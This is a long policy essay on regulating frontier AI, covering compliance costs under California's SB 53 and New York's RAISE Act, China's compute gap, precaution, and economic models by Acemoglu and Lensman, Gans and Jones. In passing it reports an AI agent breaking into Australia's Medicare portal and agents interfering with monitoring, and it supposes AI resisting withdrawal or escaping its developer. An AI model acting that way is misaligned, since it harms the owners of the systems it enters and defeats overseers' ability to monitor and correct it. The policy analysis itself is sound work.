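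Russell draws the opposite lesson from this history because he blames the accidents for the industry's decline. He notes that Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990 and that Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland later announced plans to do so. On this view, AI companies should welcome rules that prevent an AI equivalent of Chernobyl. He is probably right about the years after 1986, but American construction costs were already rising before the country's first major accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, so accidents cannot be the whole explanation.

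His argument also supports national rules less than it seems to. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design used mainly in central and eastern Europe, yet the fall in reactor construction was concentrated in democracies. An American AI company could likewise obey every American rule and still lose its customers after a disaster in another country.

The most useful warning for AI from nuclear power is about rules that change after a company has committed its money. A frontier developer, like a utility, spends heavily before it earns anything. But the delays for AI are much shorter. The voluntary American review of AI models lasts up to 30 days, and a developer can change software far more easily than a utility can rebuild a containment dome.

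Blocking new products can also keep old ones in use. After Chernobyl, democracies built so few reactors that utilities ran older ones past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues found that these older reactors had more accidents. A licensing system for AI could have the same effect if it delayed a safer new model while people kept using its predecessor.

### What the rules cost a frontier developer

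According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to assess how laws such as California's SB 53 will affect companies' practices or the risks from AI.

An earlier federal proposal gives some idea of what compliance might cost. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies with the largest models or computing clusters report to it every three months. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that officials expected this to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Trade associations said this was much too low. An executive at a cryptocurrency-payments firm suggested between $570,000 and $815,500 a year for each company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots for estimates, and the highest was 1,140 hours in the first year.

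Even the largest of these figures, $815,500, would be a minor expense for the companies concerned. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The expense would be 0.16% of revenue for a company just above that threshold, compared with 16% for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. A revenue threshold therefore addresses much of the concern that compliance favours large firms, at least for paperwork.

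The exemption is partial. Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis. But while debating the bill, legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. They also set up a consortium to create a public computing cluster for AI research, which could help universities and small companies that cannot afford their own.

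Penalties under SB 53 are also low, at most $1 million per violation according to Morrison Foerster (2025). A developer with revenue of $10 billion could face a GDPR fine of $400 million, so investors have much less to fear from SB 53 than they had from the GDPR. But with penalties this low, a company in a close race might decide that breaking the law is worth the fine.

Broader laws may be more expensive to comply with. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. That estimate dates from 2021, before Parliament added duties for general-purpose models, so it is a poor guide to what frontier developers now pay.

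Ball points out that a frontier model has to earn back its training cost quickly, so lost time could hurt its developer more than paperwork. A rule requiring approval before release could therefore cost the developer far more than one requiring a report, even if both involved the same forms.

Clear rules can also help a company sell its product. A hospital, for example, may be more willing to buy an AI system that an independent party has tested. In June, businesses that relied on Claude Fable 5 lost access to it overnight. The government had no published standard for withdrawing a model, and having one would at least have let those businesses plan.

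*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the idea that countries must sacrifice safety to innovate. It cites an analysis of 58 studies in which environmental rules consistently encouraged innovation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because pollution limits lead companies to invent cleaner machines, but a count of those inventions leaves out what the same engineers would otherwise have made. The GDPR and nuclear power better support a narrower claim, that much of the harm to innovation comes from rules that are unclear or keep changing.

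### How close China is

In American debates, the rival is nearly always China. The best Chinese models with published weights are some months behind the strongest American models, so a long delay in the United States could let China catch up.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work.

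This estimate compares two sites, not two countries, and Chinese developers can divide work among several data centres. They have also done well with limited computing power before, as DeepSeek did with V3. Huawei's chips are already useful for running models. In December DeepSeek said that the Ascend 950 handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The estimate is still good evidence that the United States has some room for rules that cause short delays, because a company with a fraction of the leader's computing power will find it hard to overtake it by training larger models.

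Chinese developers can make up some of the difference through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

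If the official is right, the fear that restraint helps rivals is partly mistaken. A company that learns from American models can follow them closely but will struggle to get far ahead, and it has less to copy if American releases slow down. If the other two are right, Chinese companies would keep advancing during an American delay. Either way, a rule requiring developers to guard their models better against copying could protect the American lead.

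China also restricts its own companies. It has rules for generative AI services, and in October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

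These controls contradict the claim that China lets its AI companies do as they like. They are much weaker evidence that China would match American restraint on dangerous models. The commerce ministry said preventing misuse was one aim, but a limit on exports doesn't stop a company from building a more powerful system in China.

### When one country can act alone

How much a rule shrinks a country's lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If a review delays every American release by 30 days while research continues, their lead in publicly available AI will fall to about five months and stay there. If a rule slows American research by 20% and China keeps its pace, the lead will shrink by 2.4 months a year and disappear after two and a half years.

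Unilateral restraint would fail if the danger came from the most powerful system anywhere and another country could soon build such a system. One country can deflect an asteroid on everyone's behalf, but an American ban on superintelligence would not stop a Chinese laboratory. For this reason, Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies alone would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run. A ban might still gain some time, which would be valuable if governments used it to reach an agreement they could enforce instead of waiting for the other side to catch up.

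Other dangers depend more on what happens at home. A rule that prevents an American company's AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers benefits the hospital whether or not China has the same rule. Requiring companies to report such incidents barely reduces the country's lead.

A country with many customers can also influence foreign companies. Johnson found evidence that foreign firms serving Europeans sometimes complied with the GDPR more fully than European firms did, possibly because the fines depended on worldwide revenue. Some companies also applied the same privacy protections everywhere, because one system was cheaper to run than two. A testing requirement for models sold in America or Europe could likewise affect a Chinese developer that wanted customers there. It would not constrain a military laboratory with nothing to sell, or a developer that published its weights and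 never sought foreign customers.

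## Deciding before the probability is known: precaution and economic models

Nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe or can be sure which early rules would prevent one. Governments still have to decide whether to act, since doing nothing is also a decision. Lawyers often approach such decisions through the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm does not justify delaying protection. Economists have built models that compare the harm from acting too early with the harm from acting too late.

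### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, governments may not postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is unsettled. Few people would reject this, since governments are rarely certain when they make decisions.

The precautionary principle settles little about AI. A critic can still deny that there is a serious threat, as the trade group Chamber of Progress did when it said the nightmare scenarios behind California's SB 1047 had "no basis in reality". Nobody can judge whether a measure is cost-effective, either, without some idea of how likely the danger is and how well the measure would work.

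The strong form goes much further. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes it as putting the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requiring regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, it also covers damage that is neither serious nor irreversible. Under this rule, an AI company would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. No existing test can reliably rule out dangerous abilities, so the rule could amount to a ban.

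Sunstein objects that regulation creates risks too. A ban on a new model might delay a medical treatment or leave software flaws unfixed, and its supporters could not prove otherwise. The precautionary principle therefore "bans what it simultaneously mandates", Sunstein writes in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*. If it forbids every step that might do harm, it forbids releasing the model, banning it and everything in between.

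This objection defeats a principle that applies to every risk equally, but real laws usually put the burden on one side. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective, but the regulator doesn't have to show that delay is harmless, so the law gives clear instructions. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle*, likewise argues that the strong form can give practical guidance, using America's chemicals law as an example. A better objection to a one-sided burden of proof is that it doesn't account for patients who die waiting for a medicine to be approved.

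In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden also use the precautionary principle to argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI. They accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival at all, but argue that precaution applies even to disputed threats and that it has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies. The principle's legal status is less settled than this suggests. They acknowledge in a footnote that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. Even if a court did recognise it, governments would still have to decide which precautions were worth taking.

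### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Someone who takes a job abroad might rent out their house for a year instead of selling it. They may earn less than from a sale, but they can move back if they hate the job.

Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value. Early action keeps options open if a catastrophe would be irreversible, because nobody could choose a better policy afterwards. But an irreversible rule would also remove options, which is a reason to wait, since the government might learn that it didn't need the rule or needed a different one.

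A simple example shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a rule costs society 10 units and prevents a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real. A government that waits will learn the truth and can then pass the rule only if it needs to, but in a share *q* of the dangerous cases it learns too late. On average, waiting costs

$$0.1\times[(1-q)\times 10 + q\times 1000] = 1 + 99q$$

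If the truth were always known in time, waiting would cost 1 on average, compared with 10 for acting now, so the option to wait would be worth 9. That value falls as *q* rises, and acting now is better once *q* exceeds about 9%.

Now suppose the early rule works only half the time, perhaps because legislators wrote it for the wrong technology, as Congress did with digital tape. Acting now costs 10 for the rule plus an average of 50 for the catastrophes it fails to prevent, or 60 in total. The government should then wait unless it expects to learn too late in more than about 60% of dangerous cases.

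That jump from 9% to 60% depends on two assumptions that are generous to waiting. The first is that a late rule always works if it comes in time, although an early one often fails. A government learns while it waits, but it may also write the rule in a panic. The second is that a government whose early rule fails can't try again. Changing either assumption greatly strengthens the case for acting now.

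| Assumption | Acting now is better if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Early and late rules always work | 9% |
| Early rule works half the time, late rule always works | 60% |
| Both work half the time | 18% |
| Early rule works half the time, but the government can replace it if it notices the failure in time | 19% |
| Both always work, and the government repeals the early rule after paying only 2 if there is no danger | 2% |

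The last two rows show how much it helps if a government can change its decision later. A rule that is easy to replace or repeal preserves much of the option value people hope to gain by waiting.

The probability of danger matters too. With the original assumptions, if the chance of danger is 3% instead of 10%, acting now is better only if *q* exceeds 33%. At 1%, acting now is never better. But a government doesn't need to know the exact probability. If it thinks that half of the dangerous cases would give no timely warning, it should act now whenever the chance of danger is above about 2%. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

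This helps less than it might, because forecasters' estimates of AI risk range from almost zero to above 50%. The costs in the example are also invented, and a small chance of losing everything can have the same average cost as a larger chance of a moderate loss, even though many people would pay extra to avoid the first. The example also assumes that waiting will eventually reveal the truth. If no new information emerged before the catastrophe, waiting would cost 100 on average and have no advantage.

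### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

The example offers only two choices, to act or to wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) considers how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology while people are still learning whether it is dangerous.

In their model, each sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be of a kind that eventually causes a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back and will suffer damage for ever. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

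A planner who cares about the whole of society should let a sector switch when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the sector's immediate gain from switching. *Q* is the quality of the old technology (*O*) or the new one (*N*), and *α* measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster, which is the product of the current probability that the technology is the dangerous kind (*μ*), the rate at which disaster would then strike (*λ*), the chance that the sector could not switch back (*η*) and the long-term loss in brackets. That loss includes the output the old technology would have produced and the new one's damage, *δ*, minus its benefit. *g* stands for the growth rates, and *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future.

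Surprisingly, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. As *g<sub>N</sub>* rises towards *ρ*, the last denominator shrinks and the possible loss becomes enormous, while a short delay gives up little of a benefit that will keep growing for decades.

The result holds only if the damage exceeds the benefit in the sectors concerned (*δ* is greater than *α*) and grows with the technology's capabilities. Even then, it holds only for a given state of knowledge and a given gap in quality between the two technologies. Faster progress also widens that gap, which is a reason to switch sooner, and this effect can be stronger early on.

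Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the old technology grows by 2% a year. They assume a 20% initial chance that the new technology is dangerous, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to include lesser harms. If it is dangerous, they assume the disaster comes after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output.

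| Growth of the new technology | First sectors should switch after | All sectors should have switched after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | about 18 years | about 40 years |
| 3.8% a year | about 9 years | almost 60 years |

The first column of dates comes from putting their numbers into the formula, and the second column contains their own dates. The faster technology should therefore start spreading earlier but finish later. Most of the delay comes from learning. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

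The conclusion would reverse if damage did not grow with capability. In a version of the model with fixed damage, the planner adopts a faster-growing technology sooner (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024, *Online Appendix*). Acemoglu and Lensman think growing damage describes AI better. That seems right for hacking, since a more capable model can break into more systems, but not for harm from incompetence, such as bad medical advice, which should become less common as models improve.

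Without regulation, companies in the model adopt AI too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Adoption may also happen in the wrong order across sectors. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to use it. A uniform tax on AI can slow adoption but cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors, with free choice elsewhere, would do better than no regulation.

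This supports early limits on particular uses more than it supports limits on building AI. In the model, a technology does damage only in sectors that have adopted it, but an AI system could escape from its developer before any other business used it. The forty-year figure also depends on numbers that nobody knows. Acemoglu and Lensman say that there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about them, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

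### Gans on learning by using

People in that model learn about the danger by waiting, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that this assumption is important, because if harms come to light only when people use AI, delaying adoption also delays learning.

Suppose AI brings a benefit *b* in each of two periods and has a probability *μ* of doing damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Adopting it fully in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. If it is, the government can withdraw it. Adopting it now is therefore worth

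$$b-\mu d+\beta(1-\mu)b$$

where *β* is the weight the government gives to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of using AI now, and the last is the benefit of continuing to use it if it turns out to be safe.

With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *β* = 0.9, a government that expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If using AI reveals whether it is harmful, the government should adopt it as long as that chance is below about 39%. Between those two thresholds, it accepts an expected loss at first because of what it might gain later.

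That calculation works only if the government can withdraw AI after discovering harm. Gans therefore compares reversible with irreversible adoption, and learning through use with learning in a laboratory. The table shows how first-period adoption under each combination differs from adoption by a government that cannot learn. An optimistic government is one that expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms.

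| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists make no change |

Even pessimists who would otherwise not adopt AI at all can have reason to try it on a small scale, whether or not they can reverse that step, if good results would justify using it more widely.

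The right policy therefore depends on the danger. Researchers can test a model's hacking skills offline, as they did when GLM 5.3 attacked copies of Firefox, so they don't need to release a model to the public to learn what it can do in this area. Laboratory tests are much less useful for learning how AI affects schools. Gans notes that AI might make assessment harder and discourage students, but could also give them new ways to learn, and a short trial might show only the harms.

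Gans has fairly ordinary harms in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and says that worries about catastrophe mostly concern AGI. Learning through use is a poor plan for a system that might resist withdrawal, because the danger could become clear too late. A government that plans to learn by letting people use AI needs a way to find out what goes wrong and the power to stop it.

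### Gans on bans, taxes and liability

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models two competing technologies, each of which may turn out to be harmful. Nuclear power is one of his historical examples. After the Second World War, engineers had two main reactor designs, light-water and heavy-water, and the heavy-water design was probably safer. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, private companies built on that work, and heavy-water reactors fell behind in most countries.

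Gans finds that putting more research into the harmful technology can sometimes be better than the usual approach of funding the neglected alternative, because a sufficiently improved version may be worth using despite the harm. When a technology is already known to be harmful, he finds that a ban on research does worse than a ban on use, because companies can keep using the unimproved version. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because it allows the use of an improved version that is worth the harm. Making users pay for harm afterwards comes closer still to the ideal, because people also take into account harms that nobody has yet confirmed.

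The ranking depends heavily on the size of the harm. Gans assumes that the harm is at most twice the benefit from one improvement in the technology, so two improvements are always enough to make up for it, but no improvement could make up for human extinction. He also limits what a company can pay to what it gains from the technology, which in some cases leads too many companies to adopt a dangerous technology. That limit matters much more for a catastrophe that would bankrupt any developer.

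In a footnote, he says a government might reasonably ban an untested technology in advance if a rival technology has proved safe and the possible harm is large or likely enough. This is fairly close to a common argument against superintelligence, that people could keep using today's narrower systems instead. But that argument would have to show that those systems are safe and offer enough of the same benefits.

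### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the response to Covid-19. The disease had a death rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it. Jones asks what a similar willingness to pay would mean for spending on AI risk.

When American agencies write safety rules, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Whether it makes sense to spend that much depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

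$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness}\times\text{risk}\times\text{value of life}$$

Here effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries deliberately low figures. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side of the equation is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

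His full model produces much larger figures. In the baseline, there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
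|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Except in the last row, these figures exclude the interests of anyone not yet born, so an argument for large spending doesn't have to depend on concern for distant generations.

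Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. But in 33% of the runs, the best amount was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending hardly reduced it.

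Those zeros show where the argument is weakest. If only a tenth of the risk were avoidable, instead of half, optimal spending in the baseline case would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Jones can take the value of a life from government guidance, but he has no comparable source for how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk. The ranges he chose, such as 0 to 100% for the avoidable share, are assumptions, so finding that heavy spending is optimal in 65% of the runs does not mean there is a 65% chance that it is right.

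In *I think we will be ok*, Gans responded that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that nobody will do so because AI is too valuable. He then argued that people would not threaten something so valuable, so a superintelligence would have no need to kill them. This second step is unconvincing because companies regularly retire valuable AI models when they have better ones, and a superintelligence might harm people for reasons other than self-defence.

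His first point is more useful, because a slowdown also counts as spending in Jones's sense. Most of the 4% of GDP that Americans "spent" on Covid-19 was lost business, and a rule that delays profitable AI has the same kind of cost. With Jones's baseline values, a rule that cost 1% of GDP a year for ten years would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about a twelfth of a percentage point. That is a small reduction, but somebody would have to give a reason to believe the rule could achieve it.

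Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, finds that in some cases people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. In earlier work, however, Jones found that a fairly large risk can be worth accepting if AI also helps people live longer.

### What asteroid spending implies about a life

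Jones calculates what governments should spend. In response, Chevalier works out how highly governments seem to value lives when they pay for protection against asteroids.

She begins with the danger to the United States. The yearly chance of an asteroid that might collapse civilisation is about 1 in 700,000. The chance of a smaller one that could cause mass casualties is about 1 in 20,000, and America covers about 2% of the Earth's surface. The combined yearly risk is

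$$\frac{1}{700{,}000}+0.02\times\frac{1}{20{,}000}\approx 2.4\times10^{-6}$$

Chevalier guesses that American planetary-defence work has halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. For a population of 340 million, it comes to about 4,080 lives saved on average. She puts the cost, generously, at $3 billion, so the price of each life is

$$\frac{\$3\text{ billion}}{340\text{ million}\times1.2\times10^{-5}}\approx\$0.75\text{ million}$$

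Jones's method would value the same life at $7.5 million, ten times as much. (This is lower than the usual $10 million because the risk comes a decade from now, when people have fewer years left to lose.)

The calculation counts a smaller asteroid that hits America as killing all 340 million people, when it would more likely destroy a city. Counting only the asteroids that could collapse civilisation raises the price to about $1.2 million a life. Chevalier also assumes that each extra dollar buys as much safety as the last. If later dollars buy less, the country could have good reason to stop at $3 billion even if it values lives more highly. She acknowledges this, and adds that ongoing monitoring costs would also raise the figure. Even so, she thinks the spending is probably low by the government's usual standards.

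If we value a life at $0.75 million instead of $7.5 million in Jones's baseline, the best amount to spend on AI safety falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. But low spending on asteroids doesn't show that Americans value their lives so little. In the 2023 survey Chevalier cites, 60% of adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. She suggests that voters may care a lot about extinction but find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough to prevent something so unlikely.

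That would be even harder with AI, because voters would have no agreed probability to go by. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the president had maintained planetary-defence spending in their 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk.

Low spending may also come from free-riding, or enjoying a benefit that someone else paid for. During the pandemic, a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. No government can reserve protection from an asteroid for its own citizens, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person on planetary defence as the United States does, and that other countries spend almost nothing.

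AI safety research has the same problem, since other countries could use the results without contributing. If the United States held back its own developers instead, Chevalier expects poorer countries to be the most tempted to take more risks with AI, because they have more to gain from the extra income.

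## Which measures can be taken early

A good safeguard to adopt early works without detailed knowledge of future AI, is easy for a government to undo, and costs little if AGI turns out to be decades away. Hiring people who can test AI models does well on all three counts. A ban on superintelligence is much harder to justify early, because lawmakers would have to describe a system that nobody has seen and persuade rival countries to join.

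### Building the capacity to act

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), call their strategy "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid strict rules for now, while spending heavily on the ability to write and enforce good ones later. Their essay, published in April 2026, rests on four premises:

1. Transformative AI might arrive within the next ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how society should handle it.
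3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

Dean Ball treats the same uncertainty as a reason to attempt only small things, whereas Winter and Bullock argue for keeping options open through preparations that would help in almost any future.

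Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals concern information. Transparency rules make companies publish facts that academics and campaigners can examine. Reporting rules make companies disclose information privately to a government agency, so these rules can cover trade secrets and security details that would be dangerous to publish. Winter and Bullock think American states can run transparency rules but that only the federal government can keep sensitive reports safe. They describe the burden of the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 as about five companies each sending an email every few months. The department itself estimated a larger burden, though a frontier developer could easily afford the work.

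Winter and Bullock also want legal protection for employees who reveal a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. Releasing a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who reported such a plan might have had no protection. Other proposals include independent audits, government security standards to stop spies from stealing model weights, and a "reserve corps" of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much money as the United States gives its counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

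The strategy is radical because of how much its proponents would spend. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth paying for, given what is at stake. This doesn't justify funding everything called "AI safety". In a third of Charles Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on AI safety was zero. The argument is convincing for testers and secure computers, which Britain has shown that money can buy.

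Libertarians object that a government with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen, and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They left wider emergency powers off their list because they believed the American government was already abusing such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. That choice was reasonable in April, but it leaves a gap. In June, officials who wanted to withdraw a model stretched export controls because they had no suitable legal power, and better information would not have given them one.

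Supervision by politicians may also be the wrong protection if politicians are the problem. When Bullock (2026) published a short version of the argument in July, a reader pointed out that the Supreme Court had just let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Building an expert staff is harder if each new president can replace an agency's leaders.

People who want strict rules immediately make the opposite complaint, that preparing to regulate protects nobody until someone regulates. Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance of passing soon, so even its supporters should back building regulatory capacity in the meantime. This is good advice as long as capacity-building and the treaty don't compete for the same political attention. But their reply doesn't cover when preparation should end and rules begin, which another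 of Bullock's readers called the harder problem.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they find in models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

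SB 53 mostly leaves the contents of the plan to the company. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the law would formalise what many frontier developers already did, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as itself. So in its first week, the law probably changed little about what the most careful companies did. Its main effect is that a company now breaks the law if it ignores its own published plan.

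After amendments, New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of California's usual 15 days, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It doesn't take effect until January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it works.

There is not much evidence about SB 53 either, but the incidents of 2026 reveal a weakness. The law treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June, it injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to tell California. Even if OpenAI did have that duty, the law would not have required anyone to tell Australia. SB 53 also treats a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a reportable incident, but only if this shows a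 materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that its agents' interference with monitoring did not qualify, because it thought the behaviour might be benign.

Legislators could fix part of this by requiring companies to report any case in which an agent breaks into someone else's system. They would have to draft the change carefully, because a company with a vague definition and 72 hours to decide will report everything, and officials may then miss the serious cases.

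SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but Winter and Bullock note that its protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage that risk. An engineer who discovered a danger by accident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report broken rules.

Even some people who oppose licensing support disclosure. Ball, for example, has drafted a transparency statute that includes safety and security frameworks and, for some purposes, takes into account whether a developer has at least 25 million American users a month.

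### Regulating companies instead of models

Any such law must define whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for entity-based regulation, which covers companies based on their size or activity. Their sample wording would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

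The usual alternative is a compute threshold, and one of their objections is that nobody has settled what to count. Developers use existing models to write training material for new ones, so a regulator would have to decide whether that compute counts toward the new model's total, and how to treat training runs that fail and restart or models that keep learning after release. If an AI covered by the law invents a way to train its successor with less compute, the successor might fall below the threshold. Lawyers could answer each of these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and companies would have good reason to stay just under the threshold.

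A more basic objection is that a danger may not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one highly capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Either might be fairly safe alone, but the two together could be dangerous. Rules about the properties of models would also miss cases where a developer lets a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fails to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

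A widely used AI system is more like a bank than a pill for regulators, since its safety depends on constant monitoring for new attacks. Regulators can approve a pill as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators watch the whole institution.

Regulating companies also avoids having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one, a question that has already caused confusion under the EU's AI Act. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems, and again before any decision likely to make those systems much more capable.

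Another option is to regulate particular uses of AI, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this can be more burdensome than regulating developers. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required paperwork for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. As they read it, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

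Companies might split themselves up to escape a spending threshold. That should be fairly easy to prevent, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are few frontier developers to watch. Small companies may also come to build dangerous models, which is a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer to it beyond making society better able to withstand attacks. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights, such as GLM 5.3, can use it for attacks without spending anything like $1 billion.

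SB 53 is partly entity-based. It applies to developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold, and imposes most of its duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is a worse test than spending for this purpose, because a start-up that had raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence but sold nothing would escape most of the law, even though it would be one of the companies officials most needed to hear from.

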